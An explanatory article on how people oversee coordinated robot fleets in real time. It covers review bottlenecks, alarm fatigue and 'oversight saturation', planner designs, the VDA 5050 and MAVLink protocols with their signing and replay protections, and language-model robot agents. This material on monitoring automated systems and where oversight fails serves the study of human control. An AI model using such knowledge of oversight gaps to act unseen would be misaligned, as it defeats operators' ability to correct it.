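# Overseeing coordinated robot fleets in real time

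## Fleets that act faster than people can review

A robot fleet is a group of robots that share tasks or space and that an operator runs as one system, such as wheeled carriers in a warehouse, drones over a search area or driverless taxis in a city. Fleets can have ten robots or thousands. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reported that the robotaxi company had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Amazon trained the *DeepFleet* (2025) models, which help plan and coordinate robot traffic, on the movements of hundreds of thousands of robots in its warehouses.

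These machines run without human help most of the time, but each fleet still has a supervisor, the person responsible for watching it and intervening. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons to keep one. A person can notice and make up for shortcomings in the automation, may know things the robots cannot sense, and can pass on a change of goal. Supervision is difficult because the robots coordinate many times a second and a person needs seconds to look at a single decision.

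### Fleets, swarms and supervisory control

A swarm is a fleet whose group behaviour comes mainly from robots reacting to each other, with little or no central planning. Each robot follows local rules based on its own state and its near surroundings, including its neighbours. Kolling and colleagues describe a model of animal groups in which each animal follows only three rules. It keeps away from others inside a small zone, lines up with those in a wider zone and moves towards those in a still wider one. Depending on the radii of the three zones and the starting positions, the group may mill about, circle in a ring or travel in parallel. Because none of the rules specifies a ring, a supervisor can't stop one by deleting the instruction that creates it.

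People use the word "swarm" loosely. The British online grocer Ocado applies it to the robots that run on rails above stacks of bins in its Erith warehouse, though by the definition above they are a fleet rather than a swarm. Paul Clarke, then Ocado's technology chief, told the engineering magazine Ingenia in *Hives of activity* that robots dodging one another on their own could never reach the required throughput, and that a central system plans their moves well ahead.

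In supervisory control, a person sets goals and intervenes occasionally, while automation controls the robot from moment to moment. The automation may run continuously until the person changes something, or it may carry out one instruction, report back and wait. Either way, the fast feedback loop runs on the robot, so a slow radio link delays the next instruction but doesn't make the robot unstable, as it can when a person steers remotely.

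Steering a robot directly also takes up the operator's attention. US civil rules for small drones bar anyone from piloting more than one aircraft at a time without a waiver. *GURU* (2026), which describes software for supervising teams of aircraft, among other uses, treats this limit as regulatory rather than technical, but as reflecting how much attention direct control requires. It contrasts the rule with OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that considered teams of up to 250 air and ground robots.

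### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases from the debate over autonomous weapons have become the usual way to describe the human role. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines them by who decides on the use of force. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it selects and fires while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it does both without human input. In a warehouse or taxi fleet, the human would correspondingly approve each action, watch and be able to intervene, or do neither.

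These labels don't guarantee that the supervision they describe is effective. Human Rights Watch therefore counts on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous when supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military ethics, uses the term *over the loop* for some intermediate cases, in which a person has strategic oversight but lacks fine control, and may have less information or less ability to intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" weapons, and that this can lead to dangerous oversights in deployment.

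One fleet can also combine several human roles. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote assistance staff do not continuously monitor any car. They answer requests from the cars, and the driving system may reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. During an ordinary minute of driving, none of these staff is on the loop in the usual sense, but when a car asks about a blocked street, a person advises it. Identifying which decisions a person can affect, and how quickly, is more useful than giving the whole fleet one label.

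### Three timescales

Motion control is the fastest layer, and nobody proposes that a person should review the corrections it makes. A drone's autopilot runs nested feedback loops. For PX4, a common autopilot, *Controller Diagrams* shows an outer loop that holds the aircraft's position and an inner loop that controls how fast it rotates. For ArduPilot, another autopilot, a reply in the forum thread *What is the EKF3 publishing frequency and PIDs loops frequency* puts almost all the loops at 400 passes a second, or one every 2.5 milliseconds.

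Coordinating robots takes from tenths of a second to seconds. This includes deciding which robot enters a junction first, which one collects the next bin and how a group closes the gap left by a failed drone. Ingenia reported in 2020 that the control system at Erith contacted each robot ten times a second, while robots passed one another at eight metres a second with less than ten millimetres to spare. At that speed, a robot travels 80 centimetres before the system contacts it again.

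Human review takes seconds to minutes. The best measurements come from a related field, self-driving cars that sometimes ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. In one meta-analysis it discusses, covering 520 cases, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Data from four vehicle manufacturers gave faster averages, between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. The distributions have long tails, so a fair number of drivers need far more time than the average.

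A fleet supervisor has a harder task than a driver, who is already inside the one vehicle that needs attention and can look up at the road. The supervisor first has to find out which of several hundred robots has the problem and what it was doing. Pressing a single stop button may take no longer than braking, but for anything that needs judgement it makes sense to treat the drivers' figures as a minimum. The network adds further delay. Waymo gives a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad, so a question and its answer spend 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in transit. Even if the person answered instantly, a fleet coordinating at Erith's pace would go through three to five rounds of messages in that time.

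### One choice in 50,000

Suppose a fleet has 500 robots and each makes ten choices a second. The fleet makes 5,000 choices a second, so a reviewer who needs ten seconds per choice can check only one in 50,000. In general, if *N* robots each make *r* choices a second and each review takes *t* seconds, one person can check one choice in *N* × *r* × *t*.

Hiring enough people to review every action is impractical, because it would take 50,000 reviewers on duty at once, or a hundred for every robot. Even if people were trained to review an action in one second, each person could review only one in 5,000. The robots could instead wait for permission before each action, which is what "in the loop" literally means. But if one reviewer approved an action every ten seconds, each of the 500 robots could act only once every 83 minutes.

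Checking a random sample works better, but it can only estimate how often a fleet goes wrong and will hardly ever catch a particular error in time to prevent it. Suppose one choice in a thousand is faulty and the reviewer recognises every fault on sight. On average, the reviewer will check a thousand choices before finding a faulty one, which takes 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. In that time the fleet makes 50,000 faulty choices, at five a second. A lower fault rate does not reduce this total, because if faults are ten times rarer, the search takes ten times as long.

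Most of the fleet's 5,000 choices a second are trivial, such as "keep going" or "slow down slightly", so a supervisor needs to see only the few that have consequences. Only software can pick these out fast enough, so the supervisor comes to depend on the filter. A filter that looks at choices one at a time would also miss some problems. If 200 robots each take the same sensible shortcut, for example, the filter would pass every choice even though the robots together would jam the aisle.

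### What a person can oversee instead

Single actions happen too fast for people to review, so they have to oversee something slower or larger. *GURU* proposes shifting the human's role from continuous piloting to mission intent, constraints, exceptions and authorisation, while the aircraft handle time-critical coordination and motion. In fleets generally, a person can oversee goals, limits, samples, alarms and logs.

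People can set a fleet's goals and limits before it acts. A supervisor has time to review a plan to search the eastern half of a forest, because the plan changes every few minutes at most. But an approved plan can still fail. *HECTOR* (2026), a study of how people can supervise robot fleets with long-running tasks, notes that no universal metric reliably predicts whether an autonomous plan will stay sound once the robots start to carry it out. Limits reduce that risk because they still apply if the plan fails. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), takes this approach. It calls for measures that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time frame and area that match what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from the operator. People exercise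 their judgement when they set the limits, hours or days before anything moves.

Alarms bring in a person during the action for the few events that software flags or robots report. They work only as long as people take them seriously. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which covers software agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on computers), uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than their overseers can follow. Reviewers start to trust the output and stop forming their own view. Repeated approval requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skill to judge the work. This can go unnoticed long before any visible failure. An organisation that tries to solve the review problem by sending its supervisors more requests may therefore end up with less scrutiny.

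Samples and logs are mostly useful for the next day's operation. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects or halts a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study behaviour over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain the system. They concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI components interact. Fleets produce plenty of data to study, with each Erith robot generating about a gigabyte a day in 2020. If one robot crashes, the logs may show that 40 others nearly crashed in the same spot.

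### What physical machines add

Software agents can also act faster than their supervisors can review, but those supervisors can often pause everything while they think, which a fleet supervisor often cannot do. A paused program generally stays in the same state. A robot moving at Erith's top speed could travel 80 metres during a ten-second review, and because it also needs room to brake, a stop command is useful only if it comes well before impact.

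Waiting for a person to decide also carries risks. A drone that hovers while it waits drains its battery, which reduces how far it can still fly to a safe landing place. The radio link may fail, leaving the supervisor unable to see or command the robot while it keeps moving under whatever rules it already has. *GURU* lists recovering a broken link among the tasks that a person handling aircraft one at a time cannot complete for a whole team before the situation changes again.

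Robot fleets also affect bystanders, such as pedestrians near a robotaxi or people under a drone's flight path, who have not agreed to take part, do not follow the fleet's protocol and may do something no planner foresaw. Some physical actions cannot be undone, such as injuring a pedestrian or dropping a parcel on someone. Software agents can do permanent damage too, for instance by sending money or leaking a file, but an operator can restore many deleted records from a backup.

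### Four tests of adequate oversight

Two general accounts of human oversight help define adequate supervision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires the overseer to have the causal power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information is available, whether people detect it and interpret it correctly, whether they can act, and whether a workable intervention exists. Leaving aside the supervisor's motives, which depend largely on hiring and incentives, these conditions reduce to four tests for a fleet.

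Evidence of trouble has to reach the supervisor, and the supervisor has to notice it. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring suffers when cues are late, hidden or scattered across systems. Even with a good display, a bored supervisor can miss signs of trouble. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering.

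To understand a problem, the supervisor has to know what is going wrong and what each available intervention would do about it. A quick reaction doesn't prove that they know this. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), a study of smells and sounds as prompts for drivers, calls takeover time informative but incomplete, because a reminder can catch a driver's attention but leave too little time to work out the situation, and a driver can move the controls quickly but clumsily.

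To prevent harm, there must be enough time to detect the problem, notice the alert, understand it, decide, send the command and let the robot respond. Some supervisors take much longer than average to respond, so a design that allows only for the average response time will fail them. More warning is not always better. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes for drivers improve once the warning time exceeds the time they need, but get worse again when it becomes unnecessarily long.

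A supervisor needs an action that makes things safer. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions. In a fleet, even a stop button that works can fail to make things safer. A supervisor may see a drone drifting, know why and press stop within a second, but still do harm if the command cuts the motors above a crowd.

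## Where a fleet's decisions are made

How well a supervisor can meet these tests depends partly on which computers make the fleet's decisions. One central program may plan for every robot, or several planners may split the work by level. The robots may instead follow fixed rules for reacting to their neighbours, or negotiate who does what. Fleets often mix these designs, which differ in where a supervisor can find the evidence they need and in how the fleet behaves when a radio link fails.

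### One central planner

A central planner receives every robot's position and destination, works out all the routes and sends each robot its next moves. The underlying problem, called multi-agent path-finding, is to move a group of robots from their starting cells on a grid to their goals without collisions. In a warehouse, the problem never ends, because each robot gets a new goal as soon as it reaches its current one. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) points out that short-sighted decisions in this setting cause lasting problems, because early plans limit which later ones are feasible.

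Planning for all the robots jointly could find the best routes, but it quickly becomes impractical as the fleet grows. *Cooperative Pathfinding* (Silver, 2005), a paper on moving characters in video games, estimates that *n* characters on a 32 by 32 grid have about 10<sup>3*n*</sup> possible arrangements, or about 10<sup>30</sup> for ten characters. Silver's alternative is to plan one character's route at a time and record in a reservation table which cell it will occupy at each time step. Later searches treat those entries as obstacles. A character can also wait a step to let another pass.

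Suppose two robots approach a crossroads made of five cells. Robot A starts in the west cell and heads east, while robot B starts in the south cell and heads north. Both would reach the centre at step 1. The planner finds A's route first and reserves it. When it then searches for B's route, the centre is already taken at step 1, so B's quickest remaining route begins with a one-step wait.

| Time step | Robot A | Robot B, shortest route | Robot B, with A's reservations |
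|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | west | south | south |
| 1 | centre | centre (conflict) | south (waits) |
| 2 | east | north | centre |
| 3 | east | north | north |

If the planner had taken B first, A would have waited instead, so the planning order determines who has priority. A bad order can do more harm than a short delay, and Silver shows a layout in which the best route for one character leaves the other with no route. He proposes planning only a few steps ahead, replanning at regular intervals and rotating the order so that each character has top priority for a while. In simulated mazes with 100 characters, planning 16 steps ahead left fewer than 2 percent short of their goals. Under the usual method in games at the time, in which a character changed its route only when it was about to bump into another, 20 percent failed on crowded maps.

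A table of cells does not catch every collision. If two robots meet head-on in a corridor and trade places in one step, neither cell is double-booked, but the robots would have to drive through each other. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) calls this a swapping conflict. To prevent it, the planner can keep a second reservation table for the connections between cells, as *On dynamic multi-agent pathfinding methods* (2026) describes. In a "following conflict", a robot enters a cell that another occupied one step earlier, as B does at step 2. The standard version of the problem allows this, but if A is slow to leave the centre, B will hit it.

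Warehouse software can guard against late robots by turning the timetable into an order in which robots pass each point. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a system in which a robot may enter a shared point only after the robot ahead of it in the order has left, even if its scheduled time has come. Each robot regularly collects the actions it is free to take, queues them and carries them out with its own controller. The tests used up to 2,000 robots in a physics-based simulator and none on a real floor. Frequent short-range planning completed the most trips when there were few robots, but planning less often and further ahead worked better when there were many. Frequent replanning can add errors because the planner has to predict where each robot will be when the new plan takes effect, and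 the prediction never exactly matches the robots' progress. A supervisor who reads the plan therefore sees only approximately what the robots are doing.

The plan is still the most informative record available in any of the four designs. It shows where each robot should be over the next few seconds and which robots are waiting for which others. It doesn't show why the planner selected this arrangement. In a fleet of 2,000, a robot may be waiting because of a chain of reservations too long for anyone to trace in time to intervene.

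A robot that loses its link finishes the actions in its queue and then waits in place. Robots that need to pass after it wait too, so one failed radio can cause a jam. If the planner fails, no robot receives new actions and the whole fleet stops. A more common fault is that the planner runs out of time, and the software needs a fallback when this happens. It could tell every robot to wait, but Yan and colleagues left this option out of their comparison because earlier work had shown that it performs badly. They tested a quick rule that moves each robot one step towards its goal, and a repair that keeps the faulty routes but inserts pauses to avoid collisions. Neither was best in every case, and the pauses appeared to cause congestion on a map of open rooms with narrow entrances.

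### A hierarchy of planners

In a hierarchy, a central planner makes the large, slow decisions and planners lower down make the quicker ones. *HECTOR* has three levels. At the top, an operator gives the fleet missions by voice, text or template, and software turns them into tasks with an order, such as finishing surveillance before starting a capture. In the middle, a planner divides the tasks among teams and picks the robots for each. At the bottom, each team shares out its subtasks, including ones it discovers as it works. Team leaders pass instructions down and progress reports up, so the operator doesn't have to deal with every robot.

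The operator can make four kinds of request: add a mission, cancel one, change a deadline or priority, or move particular robots to another mission. A map, a diagram of the tasks and a timeline for each team show the result. The software also checks whether requests contradict each other. In one simulated run, the operator raised the priority of a task but assigned ten robots required for that task to a different one. The software displayed the conflict and prompted the operator to choose which request to carry out, and the operator chose to raise the priority.

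That run had 80 robots of three types in an area of 260 by 42 metres. They completed 32 tasks, made up of 482 subtasks, in 180 seconds. The planner revised the plan 12 times, taking at most 0.87 seconds each time. By comparison, a single optimiser that assigned all the robots without forming teams averaged 90 seconds per plan, and the fleet needed 328 seconds for its missions instead of 184. A version of *HECTOR* that planned every known task at once, rather than six at a time, finished in 182 seconds, but one of its plans took 416 seconds to compute. The mission clock evidently left out planning time, so real robots would have waited far longer.

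The system also completed every task with 170 simulated robots, each with up to a 10 percent chance of failure, and planning stayed under two seconds. A more realistic simulation used 12 drones. None of the tests used real robots. The comparisons measured response times, planning times, robot use and success rates, but not how well an operator understood what the fleet was doing or how many requests one person could handle.

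The planner does not interrupt tasks already under way, even when the operator cancels their mission, so cancelling can't serve as an emergency stop. If a team's radio network splits, its separated parts can't exchange coordination messages, and if its leader drops out, the operator loses the normal route to the whole team. In a simulation where messages arrived 10 to 100 milliseconds late, a team still caught all its moving targets, but it took 41 seconds instead of 31, and the delay changed which robots chased which targets. A supervisor could not have predicted those assignments from the starting positions alone.

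### Local rules

In a swarm, no program plans how the group moves. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, a paper on computer animation, Reynolds (1987) gave simulated birds three rules, in order of precedence: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. These rules are much like those of the animal groups described earlier, except that they are ranked.

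Under the matching rule, a group can reach a decision that nobody made, as a small example shows. Three drones fly in a line at 4, 5 and 13 metres a second. The middle drone hears the other two, but they hear only the middle one. At each update, every drone changes its speed to the average of its own speed and the speeds of the drones it hears.

| Update | First drone (m/s) | Middle drone (m/s) | Third drone (m/s) |
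|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |

The drones settle at 7 metres a second, a speed that no drone had at the start and no operator ordered. This is lower than the plain average of the starting speeds, 7.3, because the middle drone's starting speed counts for three sevenths of the result and each of the others for two sevenths. The middle drone counts for more because both outer drones hear it. To explain the final speed, a supervisor would need to know every starting speed and which drones each one could hear. In a longer line, no single drone would have all of that information.

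If the link between the middle and third drones fails at the start, the first two settle at 4.5 metres a second while the third continues at 13. Ten seconds later, the third drone has flown about 85 metres further than the others, even though all three followed their rule.

*Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) presented what it called the first decentralised flock of multi-rotor drones to fly stably outdoors, with up to ten aircraft and all the computing on board. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023), Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues flew 100 drones within a circle of 125 metres' radius, each bound for its own destination, and simulated up to 5,000. Each drone broadcasts its position, velocity and destination several times a second. It chooses its own velocity by adding three terms: one that takes it towards its destination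 on a course clear of its neighbours' projected paths, one that pushes it away from any drone that is too close, and one that reduces differences in velocity between nearby drones.

If the push starts at a distance of 10 metres and grows by half a metre per second for every metre closer, a neighbour 6 metres away adds 2 metres per second. The drone follows the sum of the three parts only until the next calculation, a fraction of a second later. No computer works out a route in advance, so a supervisor can see where every drone is and where it is going, but can't look up the route it will take.

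Reading the rules helps less than it might seem. Balázs and colleagues used an evolutionary search in simulation to tune the many settings. One setting governs how much a drone sidesteps a neighbour instead of backing away from it. The search arrived at 0.42, which the researchers rounded to 0.5 for the real flights. That value works, but a supervisor can't tell from it what the group will do at 0.3. Even Reynolds, who devised the three flocking rules, found his flocks hard to direct. He said he spent a lot of time on uncooperative ones and complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own". Neural-network policies that exchange learned messages are even harder to explain, because they have no written rules.

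When one drone drops out, its neighbours leave it out of their calculations and keep flying. A drone whose radio fails while it is still in the air is more dangerous. In a system like that of Balázs and colleagues, the other drones rely on its broadcasts to avoid it, so they cannot tell it is there once the broadcasts stop. If only the link to the supervisor fails, the drones keep coordinating as before, which makes the group robust but also means it can continue an unwanted task when nobody can reach it.

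### Robots that negotiate

Robots can also divide up jobs by auction. In a simple auction, one robot or a server announces a job, each robot that receives the announcement replies with a bid based on its own position and workload, and the lowest bid wins. The auction doesn't plan routes, so the robots still need a separate way to avoid each other.

Suppose robots A and B are idle and a warehouse needs bins 1 and 2. If bin 1 is auctioned first, A wins it by bidding 10 seconds against B's 14. A then bids 25 seconds for bin 2, since it would have to go to bin 1 first, and B, which is far away, bids 40. A wins again, and the job takes 25 seconds while B stands idle. If bin 2 is auctioned first, A wins it with a bid of 12 seconds. A could then reach bin 1 only after 27 seconds, so B wins that bin with its bid of 14, and the job takes 14 seconds.

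A supervisor who checks the record of the slower auction will see that the lowest bid won each time, but not that a better division of the work existed. A central planner that compared all the combinations would have found it, though this takes much longer as the fleet grows.

If the message announcing a job doesn't reach a robot, that robot cannot bid, so a less suitable one may win. If the winner goes silent, the job remains undone until another robot notices or a timer expires. If the network splits in two, each half may award the same job to a different robot.

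Robots can also keep negotiating after the work has started. When a *HECTOR* team chases moving targets, its robots form a group around each target. A robot may switch groups if the move reduces the higher of the two groups' costs. For example, if the move would change the costs from 20 and 50 to 30 and 35, the higher cost would fall from 50 to 35. The robot announces that it intends to switch, a priority rule resolves any conflict with other robots, and the groups update their membership.

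*Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal kind of negotiation that includes human supervisors. Each robot keeps its own rules and fault-handling procedures, while a shared registry lists what each one can do and whether it is free. When a delivery robot comes to a secure door, for example, it searches the registry for a robot that can open it and sends that robot a request. The second robot's software checks the requester's permissions and both robots' rules, then accepts, defers, negotiates or refuses. If it accepts, the second robot opens the door under its own control, since permission to request help never includes permission to give orders.

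The design has supervisors at two levels. A local supervisor oversees one robot, and a fleet supervisor handles problems that involve several, such as two robots needing the same carrier at once. Problems reach the fleet supervisor in stages. A robot first tries to recover on its own, then requests help from another robot. If that fails, the fleet software looks for a robot to take over the job, and it calls a person only if it finds none. In one simulated case, a robot's gripper weakened while it carried a heavy load. Two attempts over 30 seconds failed and no other robot could help or take over, so the problem went to the fleet supervisor. This procedure spares people from small faults, but 30 seconds is a long time to rely on a failing gripper, so the time allowed for each stage has to reflect what could go wrong during it.

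Qin and colleagues tested their design only in a simulation of messages and decisions, without any physics, and mostly with four robots. Over 100 runs it completed 93 percent of tasks, about the same as a central controller's 94 percent, but it was slower to reassign failed jobs or pass them up, averaging 3.0 seconds against 2.1. It called on the fleet supervisor in 14 percent of runs, against 32 percent for the central controller, and its logs identified who had requested, carried out and supervised an action in 98 percent of cases, against 84 percent. But the researchers built the central controller themselves and designed it to handle every failure centrally, so it could not solve problems locally. They describe their reliance on baselines they built themselves as the study's most important limitation.

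The simulated messages could arrive late but never got lost, so the simulation didn't test broken links. By design, each robot can continue alone if the shared software goes down. But when the researchers removed the registry, the success rate fell from 95 to 46 percent, and in the door task from 95 to 20 percent, because robots that needed help couldn't find any. So even a fleet whose robots make their own decisions can depend on one shared directory. The design allows the shared software to be spread over several machines, which would reduce that risk.

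### The trade-off, and ways to soften it

A central planner lets a supervisor inspect the fleet's decisions in one place and halt all the robots by withholding new moves. An investigator can also reconstruct a traffic jam from a single record. But the planner is a single point of failure. Balázs and colleagues add that central control needs very stable communications and scales less well. In 2023, the largest group of drones they knew of that avoided collisions under real-time central control had 20 miniature aircraft, flying indoors with a precise tracking system. Drone shows use more than 5,000 drones, but these fly pre-programmed routes and do not resolve conflicts in the air.

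Central control suits warehouses much better than it suits drones or driverless taxis. The warehouse operator owns the floor and the network, and a wheeled robot that runs out of instructions can usually stand still. A drone waiting for instructions uses up its battery, and a waiting taxi may block a road.

Decentralised fleets keep working when they lose robots or links. But a supervisor has to piece together what the group is doing from many separate records, and a new command has to reach every robot. The checks that make negotiation accountable also take time. Qin and colleagues accept that in a military operation, or a search after a building collapse, it may be better for one commander to redirect all the robots at once.

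Hybrid designs partly avoid this choice by centralising only the decisions that benefit most. In Yan and colleagues' warehouse system, the planner fixes the order in which robots pass, but each robot controls its own motion, so a short delay doesn't require a new plan. *HECTOR* assigns teams centrally and lets the robots negotiate within them. The operator can read and change the assignments, and a team can respond to a moving target without waiting for a central decision.

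*GURU* describes a hierarchy in which learned models propose plans and actions, and a separate rules engine tests every consequential action against fixed limits before the system carries it out. People can override the system and can later see which actions the engine refused. The system's developers have used the hierarchy to coordinate simulated teams of 200 aircraft.

Hybrids still leave the supervisor with more control over the next task than over the current one. *HECTOR* lets running tasks finish. In the design by Qin and colleagues, withdrawing a robot's authority affects only its next request, although the design reserves a stronger override for exceptional cases. Both choices prevent robots from abandoning work halfway, which can itself be dangerous. But if a robot is about to hit someone, the supervisor needs a separate way to stop it that works even when the planner, team leader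 or registry has failed.

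## Messages people can read

A fleet's robots and control software usually exchange messages to carry out decisions, whichever computers make them. If people can read those messages, a supervisor or an investigator can follow much of what happened without studying the code. The messages are often simple. According to *Latent Telepathy* (2026), those in today's multi-robot systems give the sender's current or planned position. Some research robots instead learn their own messages, usually lists of numbers, whose meaning nobody has specified.

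### What makes a protocol readable

A readable protocol is a message format whose fields have published meanings that a person or program can check. One example is VDA 5050, an interface between warehouse vehicles and fleet software. Its current specification, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), gives each field a name, a data type, a definition and, where necessary, a unit. For example, a value of 1.5 in the field "maximumSpeed" means that the highest speed allowed on a stretch of route is 1.5 metres per second.

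Message fields need definitions even when their names seem clear. Under the specification, for example, a robot may report "false" in the "charging" field only if it is available to take orders. Readers could not guess this from the name, which suggests that the field only shows whether the robot is drawing power.

Every message starts with a header containing the time to the millisecond, the protocol version, the robot's manufacturer and serial number, and a counter that rises by one with each message of the same type. The network makes only one attempt to deliver most messages, so some get lost. If the log contains messages 42 and 44, an investigator knows from the counter that 43 is missing. Investigators need a complete log to show that something did not happen, for example that the software never sent a robot into a closed aisle.

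The serial number in a message identifies the robot that sent or received it, but doesn't prove who wrote the message. VDA leaves security to whoever configures the message server. It acknowledges in its rules for updating security certificates that a robot cannot verify who sent an immediate command.

### How VDA 5050 works

VDA 5050 is a specification meant to let one control system run robots from several manufacturers. The German industry associations for carmaking (VDA) and machine building (VDMA) publish it. It covers only messages and excludes traffic rules, safety requirements and cybersecurity.

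An order describes a route as a list of nodes, which are points on the map, and edges, which connect them. The fleet software marks each node and edge as released or not. The robot may drive the released part, called the base. The rest, called the horizon, is only planned. The robot must stop at the last released node unless the software extends the base before the robot gets there. The software can change the horizon at any time, but it can't change the base. Because wireless messages can be late or lost, it must treat the base as already driven.

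The length of the base also determines how far a robot can go without contact. If the connection fails, the robot keeps its order and continues to the last released node. With 30 metres released and a speed of 1.5 metres a second, it could keep driving for 20 seconds. With a shorter base it would stop sooner, but it would also brake unnecessarily whenever an extension arrived late. A robot nearing the end of its base can set a flag to request more.

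Robots send a state report whenever something relevant happens, such as passing a node, picking up a load or detecting an error, and at least every 30 seconds otherwise. The report lists the remaining route, the battery level, any load, active errors and whether someone has pressed an emergency stop. A separate message notifies the fleet software if a robot's connection breaks, so the software doesn't have to wait 30 seconds for a missed report.

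Errors have four levels, defined by what the robot can still do:

| Level | Can continue its order | Can take a new order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes | Yes | Dirty laser scanner |
| Urgent | Yes | Yes | Low battery |
| Critical | No | Yes | The load to pick up is missing |
| Fatal | No | No, a person must intervene | The robot has lost its position |

The fleet software can also send instant actions, which a robot carries out separately from its normal order. Every robot must support three of them: pause, resume and cancel. Pausing stops automatic driving without waiting for the next node and keeps the order for later. Cancelling tells the robot to stop as soon as possible, but a robot that follows fixed lines may continue to the next node, and any action that can't be interrupted has to finish first. VDA calls cancellation unreliable, since the message may never arrive.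 A supervisor therefore shouldn't treat either pausing or cancelling as an emergency stop.

VDA (2026) announced version 3.0 in April, with new features for robots that plan their own routes. The fleet software can define zones with their own rules, including zones that a robot may enter only with permission. If the robot gets no answer in time, it must treat the request as refused. These robots also share their planned paths, with expected arrival times for the nearest points. This gives a supervisor some of the information missing from the drone flights by Balázs and colleagues, where nobody could look up a route in advance.

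### What a program can check

Suppose a robot has an order numbered 1234 and travels past nodes A, B and C towards D. This simplified log leaves out the edges and most fields:

| Seconds | Message | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Order message 17 | Update 0: A, B and C released, D planned |
| 0.2 | State report 41 | Update 0 accepted, last node A, driving |
| 6.0 | State report 42 | Last node B, more base requested |
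| 6.3 | Order message 18 | Update 1: C and D released, E planned |
| 11.0 | State report 44 | Update 1 accepted, last node C, driving |
| 14.0 | State report 45 | Critical error: node D unreachable, not driving |

A checking program can confirm that update 1 starts at C, the last node that update 0 released, as the rules require. It can also confirm that the software released each node before the robot reached it, and that the robot stopped driving after the critical error. State report 43 is missing, but report 44 shows that the robot received update 1.

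The program can also find possible speeding violations. Suppose the edge from B to C is 9 metres long, with a limit of 1.5 metres a second, and the robot covered it in 5 seconds, an average of 1.8 metres a second. The specification lets a robot count a node as passed once it is within a permitted distance. If that distance is half a metre at each end, the robot may have driven only 8 metres. Its average would still be 1.6 metres a second, so it broke the limit unless the report about B went out late.

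The program could combine the logs of all the robots and look for two robots that have the same edge released in opposite directions. VDA 5050 has no rule against this because it leaves traffic management to the fleet software, so each site would have to supply its own rules. Even with those rules, the program could not determine from these messages whether D was a sensible destination.

### Drones and MAVLink

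MAVLink, a compact protocol for drones, defines its messages in files that both people and software can read. Drones broadcast streams of data, while missions and settings go to one recipient at a time, and the sender resends them if they get lost.

Each drone also broadcasts a heartbeat, a short message with its type, flight mode and status. MAVLink's *Heartbeat/Connection Protocol* gives the usual rate on radio links as one per second, and other systems treat a drone as disconnected after four or five missed heartbeats. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 40 to 50 metres in that time. MAVLink warns developers not to send heartbeats from a separate part of the program that cannot detect faults elsewhere, because a failing drone would still appear healthy.

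MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* describes an optional 13-byte signature that a sender adds to a message: a link number, a timestamp and a code computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and discards the message if the codes differ. It also discards any message with an older timestamp than the last one on that link, so an attacker can't record a landing command and replay it later. Anyone who has the key can produce a valid signature, so if a whole fleet shares one key, the signature doesn't show which drone or ground station sent the message.

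Message signing is off by default on the PX4 autopilot. Even with signing on, PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* lists messages that the autopilot always accepts unsigned, including warnings about nearby aircraft, because the equipment that sends them may not support signing. Signing doesn't encrypt messages, so eavesdroppers can read them as easily as a supervisor can. MAVLink recommends removing signatures from telemetry logs to stop attackers collecting them. This protects the key, but without the signatures an investigator can't use the log to confirm that a command was genuine.

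### Robots that talk in sentences

A message format with fixed fields covers only the situations its designers foresaw. Robots that run language models can describe other situations in ordinary sentences, which a supervisor can read without a manual.

*RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023), an early example, gave each robot arm an agent based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. The agents told one another what they could see and reach, and the last to speak summed up a joint plan. Before any arm moved, software checked whether the plan was correctly formatted and obeyed the task's rules, whether the arms could reach their targets, and whether they would collide. If a check failed, the agents received the reason and talked again.

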